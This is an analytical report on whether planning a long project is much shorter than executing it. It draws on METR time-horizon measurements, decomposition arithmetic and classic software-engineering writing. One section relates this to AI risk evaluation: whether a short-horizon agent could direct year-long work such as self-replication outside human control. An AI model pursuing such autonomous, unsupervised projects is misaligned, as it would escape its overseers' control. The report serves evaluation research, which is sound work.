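# Whether planning a long project is a much shorter task than executing it

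## What the question is and how planning time is counted

Large projects usually begin with a plan, which usually takes far less time to write than to carry out. Suppose a software engineer at a small company has a month, about 160 working hours, to move the customer records from an old database to a new one while the website stays open. The engineer spends the first two days writing a design document and the other eighteen building what it describes. On the timesheet, that is 16 hours of planning and 144 hours of execution.

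The two days of planning on the timesheet are consistent with two interpretations. Some people conclude that a long project is a set of short tasks plus a short act of planning. If so, a person or an AI system that can keep track of a project for only a few days could still direct a month or a year of work by writing the plan and handing out the parts. Others answer that the planning took only two days because the engineer has moved databases before and will keep repairing the plan for the rest of the month. Someone without that experience would either take much longer to write the plan or write a bad one quickly.

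### Design documents and work breakdowns

A design document describes the problem, what the new system must do, and what it will leave alone. It also covers the chosen approach, the alternatives the engineer rejected and why, the likely failures, and how to test the result and undo the change if it goes wrong. These documents range from two pages to forty. In the database example, the hard part is probably the weeks when both databases are running. If a customer changes her address during that time, the engineer has to have decided which database gets the new address first and which one the website uses if the two disagree.

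That answer is an interface, something that must be agreed on for two parts of a project to fit together. One programmer can write the copying program and another can change the website's address form with little discussion, as long as both stick to the interface. If the interface is wrong, the project fails even if both programmers do their jobs perfectly.

A work breakdown is a plan arranged as a tree, with the whole project at the top. The next level divides the project into copying the old records, syncing the two databases, changing the website and making the final switchover. Each of these is divided into smaller tasks, down to leaf tasks, which somebody carries out without dividing them further, such as "convert the old phone numbers to the new format" (half a day). Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller ones whose results combine into the whole.

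The breakdown shows how the work is divided, and the design document contains most of the reasoning. In this report, a plan needs enough of both for other people to carry out the parts. "Copy data, update site, switch over" takes ten seconds to write, but nobody could work from it without redoing the thinking.

### Three quantities behind "planning time"

Suppose the engineer keeps an honest log for the month. It has the 16 hours for the design document. It also has half an hour at the start of each of twelve leaf tasks, spent working out how to go about it, which makes 6 hours. And in the third week the engineer discovers that some old records belong to two customers at once, and spends 10 hours reworking the design. The total planning effort, counting every level and every revision, is 32 hours. That is a fifth of the month, twice what the document alone suggests. (A stricter bookkeeper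 would drop the half hours and a looser one would add meetings; what counts as planning is itself in dispute.)

The longest planning step is the largest single piece of planning that one planner must do without handing it over. The document took 16 hours, but the engineer could have passed the section on testing to a colleague with a page of notes. Suppose the decision about how to keep the two databases in agreement could not be split, because it affected everything else, and took 5 hours. The longest planning step is then 5 hours, while the project's total planning time is 32 hours.

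Prior experience is what the planner must already have learned from earlier work to make a good plan. It does not appear in the log. Perhaps the engineer has done two such moves before and lost a weekend's orders during one of them, which is why the design document has a page on mismatches between the databases.

A project's planning can be small by one of these measures and large by another. If forty people each plan for two hours, the total planning effort is 80 hours, half the month, but the longest planning step is only 2 hours. In a project big enough to need plans within plans, the total can grow with each level of planning while the longest step stays the same length. If someone who has done ten such moves writes the whole plan in one afternoon, the total and the longest step are both 4 hours, but the prior experience runs to years. A new graduate given the same afternoon might write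 a plan that looks much the same but fails in the second week.

Total planning effort matters least for the claim that an agent limited to short tasks can direct a long project, because more planners can share the work. The claim depends on the longest planning step, which by definition can't be divided, and on whether the agent has the relevant experience or can get it from somewhere.

### How long a task AI systems can complete

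The usual yardstick for how much work an AI system can hold together is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, estimated the rest, and had AI agents attempt the same ones. For each agent they then fitted a curve:

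p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes people and p is the agent's chance of success. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, because the bracket is zero when t equals h.

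The stricter 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% time horizon.

Hours here mean the time a person would need. According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. So "an agent that can work coherently for a few days" has to mean one that can do work that takes a person a few days.

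METR requires a task to be a coherent unit that "can't be trivially split into independent pieces". By that rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. The database move falls between the two, because it can be split, but only after someone has thought about it for two days. The definition does not settle whether the move is a 160-hour task or a 16-hour task followed by many small ones, because that depends on what it takes to do the splitting.

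The measure also deliberately excludes prior experience. David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind it, said in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP) that they wanted to factor out expertise and get closer to something like the number of actions a task requires. The host, Daniel Filan, raised the concern that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving an easy differential equation both take a couple of minutes if only people who know how are timed. Similarly, a design document timed on people who can write good ones counts as a 16-hour task, no matter how many years of experience they needed to write it.

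Already knowing the context can give someone a large head start. In a small test that Kwa and colleagues ran on METR's own code, skilled outside contractors who lacked that context took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code. If the same ratio held for design documents, which nobody has shown, the engineer's two days would become 80 to 288 hours for an outsider, and the upper end of that range is longer than the project.

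### METR's warnings, and the newest figures

In January 2026 one of the 2025 study's main authors published a list of cautions on METR's website, including that speculation about horizons of months or years is "fraught". Every task in the suite is self-contained, but most months-long work requires collaboration. It is unclear what a very long horizon would mean. A three-year horizon could mean that a system can replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or that it can do the project with no feedback at all. METR had no tasks with back-and-forth between the system and a human, so the author thinks there is no right answer. Nobody has specified the population of tasks that the suite samples, and different reasonable ways of extending the suite to longer tasks could also give quite different trends.

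All of these apply to the month-long database move. An engineer on that job asks colleagues questions, learns that priorities have changed, and reads the comments in the old code. A 160-hour horizon on METR's kind of task would not show that a system could do that job.

The figures have still risen fast. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In the original study, the best model of early 2025 managed 110 minutes.

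The estimate of "about a week" should have wide error bars. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A proportional interval around 40 hours would be about 18 to 220 hours, which includes the length of the whole month-long project.

The problem is a shortage of long tasks. The suite METR (2026) was using in March had only about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and METR later marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on its measurements page. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the November update adds much longer tasks. These should narrow the range, but their lengths are estimates, and any errors in them carry through to the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon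 trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the earlier data and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling time.

Going from a week to a month takes two more doublings, or about seven months at the recent pace. Progress may not be that steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

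Horizons on everyday work look much shorter. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which would put the 50% horizon on that work at a few hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long at 80% success. Naam's explanation is that real work is messier, which surely accounts for a large part of the gap. Some of it may also come from whose working time is used to measure task length. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the pace of researchers who know the code, while METR's reflect low-context workers, who know their own part and the written notes but not the project as a whole, then OpenAI's estimate for the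 same job will be much shorter.

The 16-hour design document fits well within the week-long horizon of 40 hours. But if the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, it is only 7 to 10 hours. The document would then be too long for reliable work, while the longest planning step, at 5 hours, would still fit. So it matters a good deal whether one compares the horizon with the whole document or with the longest planning step.

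Planning may also be harder for these systems than its length suggests. METR's suite consists mainly of tasks that a program can score. A design document can't be scored that way, because its quality becomes clear only weeks later, when people see whether the parts fit together. The November update included some work that is similarly hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

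### Why AI risk assessment cares

Evaluators measure horizons partly to judge what a system could do unsupervised. Kwa and colleagues mention the autonomous development of weapons and self-replication outside human control, and either would presumably be a long project. Whether a system that fails at tasks longer than a week could still direct a year-long project depends partly on how long the planning takes. If the longest planning step is two days, and workers (people or other AI agents) can carry out the leaf tasks from written notes, then the system's short horizon is weak evidence that it could not run the project. If a workable plan takes months to make, or takes experience that the system lacks and cannot get from others, the short horizon is a real obstacle and evaluators can give it some weight. For now, the top-level planners are mostly human. In the arrangement that OpenAI's *Research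 acceleration* (2026) describes, agents carry out well-defined research tasks of up to a few days, and people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

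## The case that planning is short at every level

People who think a short horizon is no great obstacle usually start by claiming that hardly any long project needs one person to keep all of it in mind from beginning to end. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, contains an early version of this claim. Ngo wrote it two years before METR published its first horizons.

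Ngo proposed treating artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) as a scale rather than a single threshold. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it does better at most kinds of mental work than the majority of experts do when each has only time t to finish. A one-minute AGI has to beat experts given a minute for tasks such as looking up a fact or justifying an opinion, and a one-day AGI has to beat experts given a day for tasks such as negotiating a business deal or developing a new app. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that its own measure is similar.

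The scale stops at one year because Ngo thought a one-year AGI would have to beat people at basically everything. Some projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, take people much longer, but he wrote that these "can almost always be decomposed into subtasks that don't require full global context", even though people often find that context helpful.

This claim is weaker than it may sound. A year is about 2,000 working hours. Ngo also listed supervising large projects as a one-month ability, alongside founding a startup and writing a new operating system. By his scale, an agent that can work coherently for only a few days can't yet run a large project.

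Ngo expected AI to get good at writing plans before it got good at following them. He gave better than even odds that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any individual human at writing effective plans across a wide range of fields, while the best humans would still be better at sticking to a plan over several days. The prediction about sticking to plans held up, since the longest time horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours. The prediction about writing plans proved controversial. Ngo played down its importance, arguing that writing a plan is of limited use because the best plans often amount to trying something, seeing what happens and trying again.

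Planning is also hard to score. The closest evidence is the test in which METR found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Even in that test, Faisal reports that the best model reached "borderline above the bar" this November, while every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

### From an hour's debugging to a year's work

Cotra, who works at METR, made a bolder argument in March 2026. She began with a one-hour job, debugging a single failing test. It would go badly if one person had to add a line that prints a value, another had to read the error message, and a third had to change the code, because the right next step depends on all the earlier ones and on the exact state of the code. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to divide. But whoever writes the game's rules soon needs to know how the graphics work, and it is probably fastest for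 one person to do the whole job, making a hundred small decisions in a day.

A month's work can be divided fairly well. In an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the page for managing the stock. A design document that explains how the pieces fit together may help even someone working alone. Cotra thinks projects that take several person-years can and should nearly always be divided. She suspects that most large software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

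She wrote that if an extreme version of that is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks (two working weeks) should be able to make progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would spend their week working out how to divide the current goal, and worker agents would each do a part. All of them would keep records good enough that no agent would have to learn the whole project.

Cotra didn't think this would fully work, partly because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. But she thought it might work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software. Agents are cheaper and far more patient than people, so they could keep much more thorough notes than any human team would put up with.

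Agents can't yet complete 80-hour tasks consistently, which is a stricter condition than succeeding half the time. The 50% horizon is about one doubling short of 80 hours, and the 80% horizon is probably three or more doublings short, a gap that would take about a year to close at the recent pace. Cotra guessed in March that the 50% horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. That now looks too high, but the error bars are wide enough that it could turn out right.

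Her examples are good evidence that people can divide long projects, but much weaker evidence about how long it takes to work out how to divide them. It is easy to separate an online shop's checkout from its stock page because programmers have already built thousands of shops that way.

Mathematics is a harder case, and Ngo and Cotra treat it differently. Ngo used Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a long project that can be split into parts. Cotra suggested that a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year might be doing a "real" year-long task. Both could be right, since different people can check different steps of a finished proof, but nobody could have listed those steps at the start.

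### Team time and solo time

If long projects are easy to divide, the time one person would need is a poor guide to how hard they are. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, conjectured that the calendar time a large team would need might be a better guide. Cotra gives his example of counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse. This might take one reader 10 hours, but 300 people could each take a page and finish in a minute or two, so it is a very short task by Cunningham's measure. Debugging a failing test is a one-hour task by either measure, because extra people don't help.

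Solo time and team time have been close for METR's tasks, which are hard to split. Cotra expects the two to diverge rapidly for longer tasks. Suppose a 1,000-hour project takes a team only slightly longer than a 100-hour project. An agent that can do the smaller project can then almost do the larger one, and its horizon in solo hours could jump tenfold after a modest improvement. If Cunningham is right, horizons should start to grow faster than exponentially at about their present length.

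The January cautions from METR (2026) include the similar point that an AGI would presumably have no upper limit on its horizon, so horizon growth has to speed up eventually. Nobody has much data on when it will speed up or by how much, and forecasts are very sensitive to both. In the AI Futures timelines model, changing the parameter that controls this effect can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" AI from 2028 to 2050.

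METR's tasks show no clear sign of the divergence. If long tasks were bundles of short ones, they should be barely harder for AI than medium ones, and a graph of difficulty against human time should flatten at the long end. In Fithian's refitted data, the graph was nearly flat only between 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere, difficulty rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of human time. This is only weak evidence against Cunningham, because METR's suite leaves out divisible tasks.

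Team time also isn't quite the right measure for an agent that can work only in short stretches. Suppose the database move consisted of forty half-day tasks that had to be done one after another. A large team would be no faster than one person, so the team time would be the full 160 hours. But if each worker could pick up the job from the last one's notes, nobody would have to work coherently for more than half a day. Ngo's claim covers this case, since it requires only that the subtasks not need the global context, whether or not they run at the same time.

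### The arithmetic of a work breakdown

A calculation shows why planning could stay short however large the project gets. Suppose a project takes 160 hours to execute, not counting planning. One planner divides it into 8 parts of 20 hours each, and someone then divides each part into 8 tasks of 2.5 hours. That makes 64 tasks and 9 acts of planning, one at the top and eight below it. If each act takes 3 hours, planning takes 27 hours in total, which is 17% of the execution time, but no single planning step is longer than 3 hours.

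Adding another level makes the project eight times larger. Execution then takes 1,280 hours, about eight months for one person, and the 73 acts of planning take 219 hours. Planning time is still 17% of execution time, and the longest planning step is still 3 hours.

| Levels of planning | Execution (hours) | Leaf tasks | Acts of planning | Total planning (hours) | Planning ÷ execution | Longest planning step (hours) |
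|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 15.0% | 3 |
| 2 | 160 | 64 | 9 | 27 | 16.9% | 3 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 512 | 73 | 219 | 17.1% | 3 |
| 4 | 10,240 | 4,096 | 585 | 1,755 | 17.1% | 3 |

To get the general rule, let c be the hours that each act of planning takes, k the number of parts it produces, ℓ the length of a leaf task in hours, and d the number of levels of planning. Then:

acts of planning = 1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1) = (k^d − 1) / (k − 1)

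total planning = c × (k^d − 1) / (k − 1)

execution = ℓ × k^d

Dividing the second line by the third gives

planning ÷ execution = c / ((k − 1)ℓ) × (1 − 1/k^d)

The last bracket is already 0.98 in the two-level example and gets closer to 1 with each added level. So the share approaches c/((k − 1)ℓ), which is 3/(7 × 2.5), or 17.1%. This limit does not depend on the size of the project.

Most of the planning is near the bottom of the tree. In the three-level project, 64 of the 73 planning acts divide a 20-hour job into 2.5-hour ones. If workers could do the 20-hour jobs without dividing them further, planning would take only about 2% as long as the work. This share also depends on how many parts each job is divided into. Dividing everything in two would raise it to 120%, while dividing everything into twenty would cut it to 6%. But twenty parts make 190 pairs that might need an interface, compared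 with 28 for eight parts, so 3 hours would probably no longer be enough to plan each division.

The argument works even if planning isn't quick. If every planner takes Cotra's full 80 hours and every leaf task also takes 80 hours, a project with three levels of planners has 40,960 hours of execution, about twenty years for one person. Planning adds 5,840 hours, or 14%, but no agent has to do more than two weeks of work in one piece.

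All this assumes that planning a node of the tree takes the same time however much work lies beneath it. In the last example, a planner takes two weeks to divide the work into eight parts, whether it is twenty years of work or four months.

Planning could plausibly be short at every level, because a planner at the top can leave out more detail. The person who first divides up the database move doesn't need to think about the format of phone numbers. That person has to settle only a handful of parts and interfaces, and so does the person who divides up the copying. Large organizations seem to work roughly this way, since the head of a big company has no more hours in the week than the head of a small team.

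But the planner at the top can leave out only the details that don't affect the interfaces, and someone has to work out which those are. If the time this takes grows with the amount of work below, as Cotra's two-month estimate implies, the longest planning step grows with the project and will eventually exceed any fixed horizon.

The same tree shows how extreme the implications of Cunningham's conjecture could be. If there are enough workers and no part has to wait for another, the team time for the 160-hour project is 3 + 3 + 2.5 = 8.5 hours. Each further level multiplies the work by eight but adds only 3 hours to the team time, so with two more levels a team could finish 10,240 hours of work in 14.5 hours. No real team does five years of work in two days, because parts do wait for each other and plans turn out to be wrong. The tree is best seen as a limit on how fast a team could finish.

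It also assumes that every piece succeeds. If each of the 64 leaf tasks and 9 acts of planning in the smaller project has a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them do is about 2%. Checking the work and redoing what fails adds only about 5% to the total work if someone notices each failure immediately. This is realistic for the phone numbers, because a program can check their format. But a bad decision about which database gets a new address first might go unnoticed until both have been running for weeks.

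### Two hours of guidance for months of work

Evidence from easy-to-verify software projects comes close to demonstrating that planning is much shorter than execution. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two software engineering ("SWE") projects that would take people an estimated 3 to 30 person-years each. A researcher at Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, which metrics to use and what infrastructure to build on. AI agents then did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects, or roughly 500 to 2,000 hours. The written guidance therefore took at most 0.4% as long as the work.

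The total planning effort was certainly larger, because the agents planned as they went, and the researcher had to remind them of the priorities and nudge them to continue when they stopped too early. The code quality was low. Still, the result is impressive and is what one would expect if a short plan at the top were enough.

The explanation may be specific to this kind of work, though. The agents could write automatic tests and keep improving the program until it passed more of them. A detailed plan was less necessary because the tests revealed problems caused by poor early decisions, and the agents could then fix them. Redwood's researcher also found agents especially good at writing replacements for existing software, where the original developers have already decided what the program should do.

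On an AI research task that depended more on good ideas, the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. The researcher expects software that relies heavily on algorithms or runs on many machines at once to be harder to build by small improvements. Redwood Research leaves open how often someone has to understand the whole of a complex program rather than just keep improving the pieces.

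### Whether doing the parts means knowing the parts

In an online discussion of METR's chart, one commenter argued from everyday experience that planning is short. The commenter does long tasks as a series of small ones, and both the small tasks and working out what to do next take less than a day. The commenter concluded that a team of agents that can each do only short tasks should at some point become capable of much longer ones. Another commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because an AI might be able to do every component of a task without knowing that those are the components.

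The reply is logically right, since someone who can lay bricks, fit pipes and wire sockets may not know how to organize the building of a house. But the first commenter had counted working out what to do next as a separate task, and had claimed only that it was short. A further reply gave the example of an ordinary manager. Breaking up projects is a fairly short task for the manager, and it already requires knowing what the parts are. Why would an AI fail at that task if it can do other tasks of the same length?

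One reason is that the first commenter has been on the project all along. Someone who remembers most of what has happened and needs only a refresher on the rest can work out what to do next in less than a day. A low-context worker would have to learn all of it from the notes.

The manager may also plan quickly because of years spent on similar projects, which a time horizon deliberately excludes. A reader of Ngo's post gave an example from early design work on an unusual type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Over a month or two, the reader developed a set of concepts for thinking about the device. After that, the reader could immediately list the consequences of a suggested change, such as using a less powerful laser, and start proposing fixes. Ngo replied that a month of new lidar research is a one-month task, and that his framework predicts it will take a one-month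 AGI. If the reader had then divided the rest of the lidar project into eight parts in an afternoon, the tree would include the 3 hours of planning but not the month of research that came before it.

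## The case that a good plan needs the work to have been done

People who give examples like the lidar project may be making either of two claims. One is that dividing a project precisely enough for strangers to carry it out takes a long time, even for someone who already knows everything relevant. The other is that some of the relevant knowledge doesn't exist when the project starts, because people get it only by building things.

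If the knowledge needed for a good plan comes from doing the work, somebody has to build something before anyone can write that plan, however long the planner can think. A planner that can handle longer tasks would be enough if the only difficulty is that precise planning takes a long time.

### Two months to divide six

Cotra guessed that cleanly dividing up a six-month project might take two months. Her reason, given in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), was that even on teams that track every task in software, people benefit a lot from an intuitive sense of the bigger picture that the tracking doesn't fully capture. A plan for workers who lack that sense has to be precise enough to make up for it.

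Two months is about 330 working hours, three doublings beyond the present 50% horizon of roughly a week. At the recent pace, the horizon would reach that length in eleven months. But her ratio matters more than the number of months because it affects the work breakdown.

In the earlier calculation, planning a job took 3 hours, whatever its size. If planning instead always takes a third as long as doing the job, planning the 160-hour project as a whole takes 53 hours. Planning each of its eight 20-hour parts takes 6.7 hours, which adds another 53. The total is 107 hours, compared with 27 before.

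To get the general rule, let E be the hours of execution and a the fraction of the work that planning takes, with k parts in each division and d levels of planning as before. The level that is j steps below the top has k^j jobs, each with E/k^j hours of work beneath it. Then:

planning at each level = k^j × a × E/k^j = aE

total planning = d × a × E

longest planning step = a × E

Every level takes the same amount of time, so planning takes a larger share of the project as levels are added. With three levels, it takes as long as the execution. The last line is a bigger problem for an agent with a short horizon. If its horizon is h, it can plan projects of at most h/a hours, which is 120 hours for a 40-hour horizon and a ratio of one third. Dividing up the work would therefore let the agent direct a project only three times as long as one it could do alone. Extra levels wouldn't help, because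 the top step sets the limit.

This calculation is probably too harsh, because Cotra's two months seem to cover the whole job of dividing the project, while the calculation adds another third at every level. A planner could also delegate part of the top step. In the database example, 5 of the 16 hours could not be split. If the same proportion of the top step could not be split in the 160-hour project, its longest step would be 17 hours, and a 40-hour horizon would be enough for a project of about 380 hours. The longest step would still grow in proportion to the project.

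Planning time might also grow with the size of the job, but more slowly. The table compares this middle case with a fixed 3 hours and a constant third. In the middle case, planning time grows with the square root of the work being planned, starting from 3 hours for a 20-hour job.

| Execution (hours) | Longest step: fixed | Longest step: square root | Longest step: one third | Total planning: square root | Total planning: one third |
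|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 3 | 6.7 | 3 | 6.7 |
| 160 | 3 | 8.5 | 53 | 32 | 107 |
| 1,280 | 3 | 24 | 427 | 284 | 1,280 |
| 10,240 | 3 | 68 | 3,413 | 2,339 | 13,653 |

In the square-root case, a 40-hour horizon would be enough to plan about 3,600 hours of work, nearly two years for one person. Much of the disagreement about short horizons could therefore be about how fast planning time grows with project size, and all three rules in the table are guesses.

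There is some indirect evidence that precision is a large part of the work. When the best model's horizon on METR's tasks was about 12 hours, Cotra thought that agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software. One example was a compiler for the programming language C, which translates C programs into instructions that a computer can run. People had spent years settling exactly what a C compiler should do before any agent started on one.

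Winston Royce, who spent the 1960s on software for planning and controlling spacecraft missions, gave an older estimate in *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970). He wrote that a 30-page specification was enough to buy a $5 million piece of hardware, while $5 million of software needed about 1,500 pages. One person writing a page an hour, which would be fast, would need more than nine months. That was probably still a small share of the labor that $5 million bought in 1970, and several people could write different chapters. So Royce's figure supports the claim that precise plans are long, but it is little evidence of how long the longest planning step takes.

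### Problems that nobody knows how to divide

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that the difficulty starts before anyone writes a specification, because working out how to divide a problem is often the hard part. He was criticizing proposals to answer hard questions with a huge tree of AI systems, each imitating a person who has little time and can pass smaller questions down to others.

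Wentworth grants that good divisions exist, such as production lines and competitive markets with interchangeable products. But he thinks people can't divide problems in general. A tree needs a good division at every level, so a single part that nobody knows how to divide can spoil the whole tree.

One of Wentworth's examples is a contract, where the business owner knows what it should achieve and the lawyer knows the law. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually produce a much better contract than the two would by dividing the work. He had seen the same thing at technology companies, where product designers who could program did far better than a designer and an engineer working together. This is presumably because what the owner should ask for depends on what the law makes possible, and neither person can list in advance everything the other needs to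 know.

An engineer who replied to Wentworth described the same problem on hardware teams of about ten people. The engineer often sketched algorithms, read laser specifications and worked out what the customer really needed, despite not being the best person for any of these jobs. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change the algorithm. If a planner had given the laser and the algorithm to two different workers who each knew little about the rest of the project, that solution would have been very hard to find.

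The obvious objection is that companies with hundreds of employees get more done than any individual. Wentworth answered that a hundred people also have a hundred times as many hours, and that the question is whether they can do the work without any one person doing a large piece of the thinking. That seems right, and it is the same as asking how long the longest planning step is. However, he sounds more confident than his evidence warrants. The evidence is mostly his own experience at work and experiments by Ought, a research nonprofit, in which people with a few minutes each tried to solve problems together. He called the piece a rant and said it gave his intuitions, which were harsher than his considered view.

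He also accepted one reason AI systems might do better than people. If all the workers are copies of one system, they need to develop a good handover procedure only once, whereas every new employee has to learn the company's procedures. This would make a good division of the work easier to use, but someone would still have to find that division.

### Building it once to find out

In a 1970 paper, Royce drew a sequence in which a team completes the requirements, then the design, then the code and then the tests, but he wrote that carrying it out as drawn "is risky and invites failure". Many people nonetheless remember the paper as the source of this "waterfall" method.

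Testing came last, so the team didn't find out how fast the program ran or how much storage it used until then. Royce thought nobody could work these out precisely beforehand. If the program was too slow or used too much storage, a small patch wouldn't fix it. The team would have to change the design or the requirements, and could expect to overrun the schedule or the budget by up to 100%.

For a new kind of program, he therefore recommended doing the job twice. The team would first go through the entire process in miniature to build a pilot version. The customer would get the second version, at least of the critical parts. The pilot might take 10 months of a 30-month project, or perhaps 3 months of a 12-month one.

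A third and a quarter are close to Cotra's ratio, and to the third of a schedule that Frederick Brooks, who had managed IBM's OS/360 operating system, set aside for planning. The match is loose because Royce's figures are calendar time, and a pilot built by a small team would use a smaller share of the working hours. A pilot also includes programming and testing, which most people wouldn't log as planning. But if the final plan depends on the pilot's results, the planner can't finish any sooner by thinking harder.

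Royce thought a three-month pilot needed people with an intuitive feel for analysis, programming and design, who could quickly sense where the trouble would be and ignore the straightforward parts. Three months would be enough because of their prior experience.

In 1975 Brooks made the advice more general: "Plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow." He observed that the first version of a system is usually too slow, too big or too awkward to use, so the team will have to redesign it whether or not the schedule allows for it. The manager can only choose between planning for the redesign and delivering the bad version to customers.

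Twenty years later Brooks took part of this back. The 1995 edition of his book has a section headed "Don't Build One to Throw Away", according to Cisco Press's contents list, and another recommending an "incremental-build model". He had come to think that building a whole system, discarding it and building another still assumed the waterfall model. He now thought it better to get a small version running early, test it with users and keep adding to it. He still doubted planning by thought alone. *Brooks' view*, a University of Washington lecture slide, quotes him as saying of complex designs that "there is no hope of getting them right first time by pure thought".

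The revision partly supports the view that planning can be short. Instead of waiting ten months for a pilot, a planner might wait two weeks for something that runs, plan the next addition, and wait again, so no single step needs to be long. But the planning now continues until the project ends, and somebody has to remember the lessons from each round.

### Plans that look finished from the start

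*A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) gives seven reasons why nobody will ever design software in a perfectly rational way. Customers rarely know exactly what they want. Designers learn many of the details only as they build, and some of these invalidate the design and force them to backtrack. Even if designers had all the facts, there would be too many to grasp at once. They cope by dividing the problem into parts, but until they have done so they are bound to make mistakes, presumably including mistakes about where to divide it.

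The other reasons are that outside circumstances change, people make errors anyway, designers are attached to ideas from earlier projects, and companies encourage them to reuse software written for something else. These would spoil plans too, but they don't show that a planner has to do the work first. The point about details does show this, and the point about customers supports it somewhat, because customers often discover what they want when they see something they don't want.

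Parnas and Clements recommended faking a rational process by writing the documents it would have produced. Where a fact is missing, the designers note the gap and carry on as though they expected that part to change. When they find a mistake, they correct it and every later document that depends on it. The finished documents read as if the designers had known everything from the beginning. Mathematicians do the same when they publish a proof much neater than the first one they found.

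This can mislead anyone who judges planning time from finished plans. If the engineer in the database example follows this advice, the final document will have a tidy section, just where a reader would expect it, on the records that forced a redesign in the third week. Someone reading the document a year later might well guess that the whole plan took two days.

Parnas and Clements still thought early planning was useful. A team that looks for the facts before it starts programming won't find all of them, but it will design better and backtrack less.

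### What the documents leave out

The computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that documents could contain the most important knowledge. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that people have a theory of something if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program know how each part relates to the outside world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change it when the world changes.

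Naur's main example is a compiler. Group A had written one that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B was motivated and had the full program with notes, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Yet group A found that several of group B's major proposals for adding the new features ignored facilities already built into the compiler, which the documents discussed at length. These proposals relied on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Group A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

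Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that the many additions to it had made it ineffective.

Naur's two cases don't establish his conclusion that rebuilding the theory of a program from its documents alone is "strictly impossible". One is the compiler, and the other is a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines that its long-standing programmers could repair much more easily than trained outsiders could. Both show that the documents left out something valuable, or at least that readers failed to get it from them. In METR's small test, the outside contractors were far slower than the maintainers, but they could do such work.

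Brooks (1995), in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, says he had seen perhaps half a dozen attempts to move a software project from one laboratory to another, and none succeeded. The new team always in effect started over, despite having good documentation, some well-advanced designs and a few people from the old team. Brooks blamed the breakup of the old team, which may have meant losing morale and habits as much as knowledge.

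If Naur is even partly right, a planner can't write the plan and leave. Workers will keep proposing changes that satisfy the plan but damage the design, and someone who understands the design has to catch them. Group A's members did this at once, so a short time horizon wouldn't be what made it hard for an agent. The agent would need to know what group A had learned by building the first compiler.

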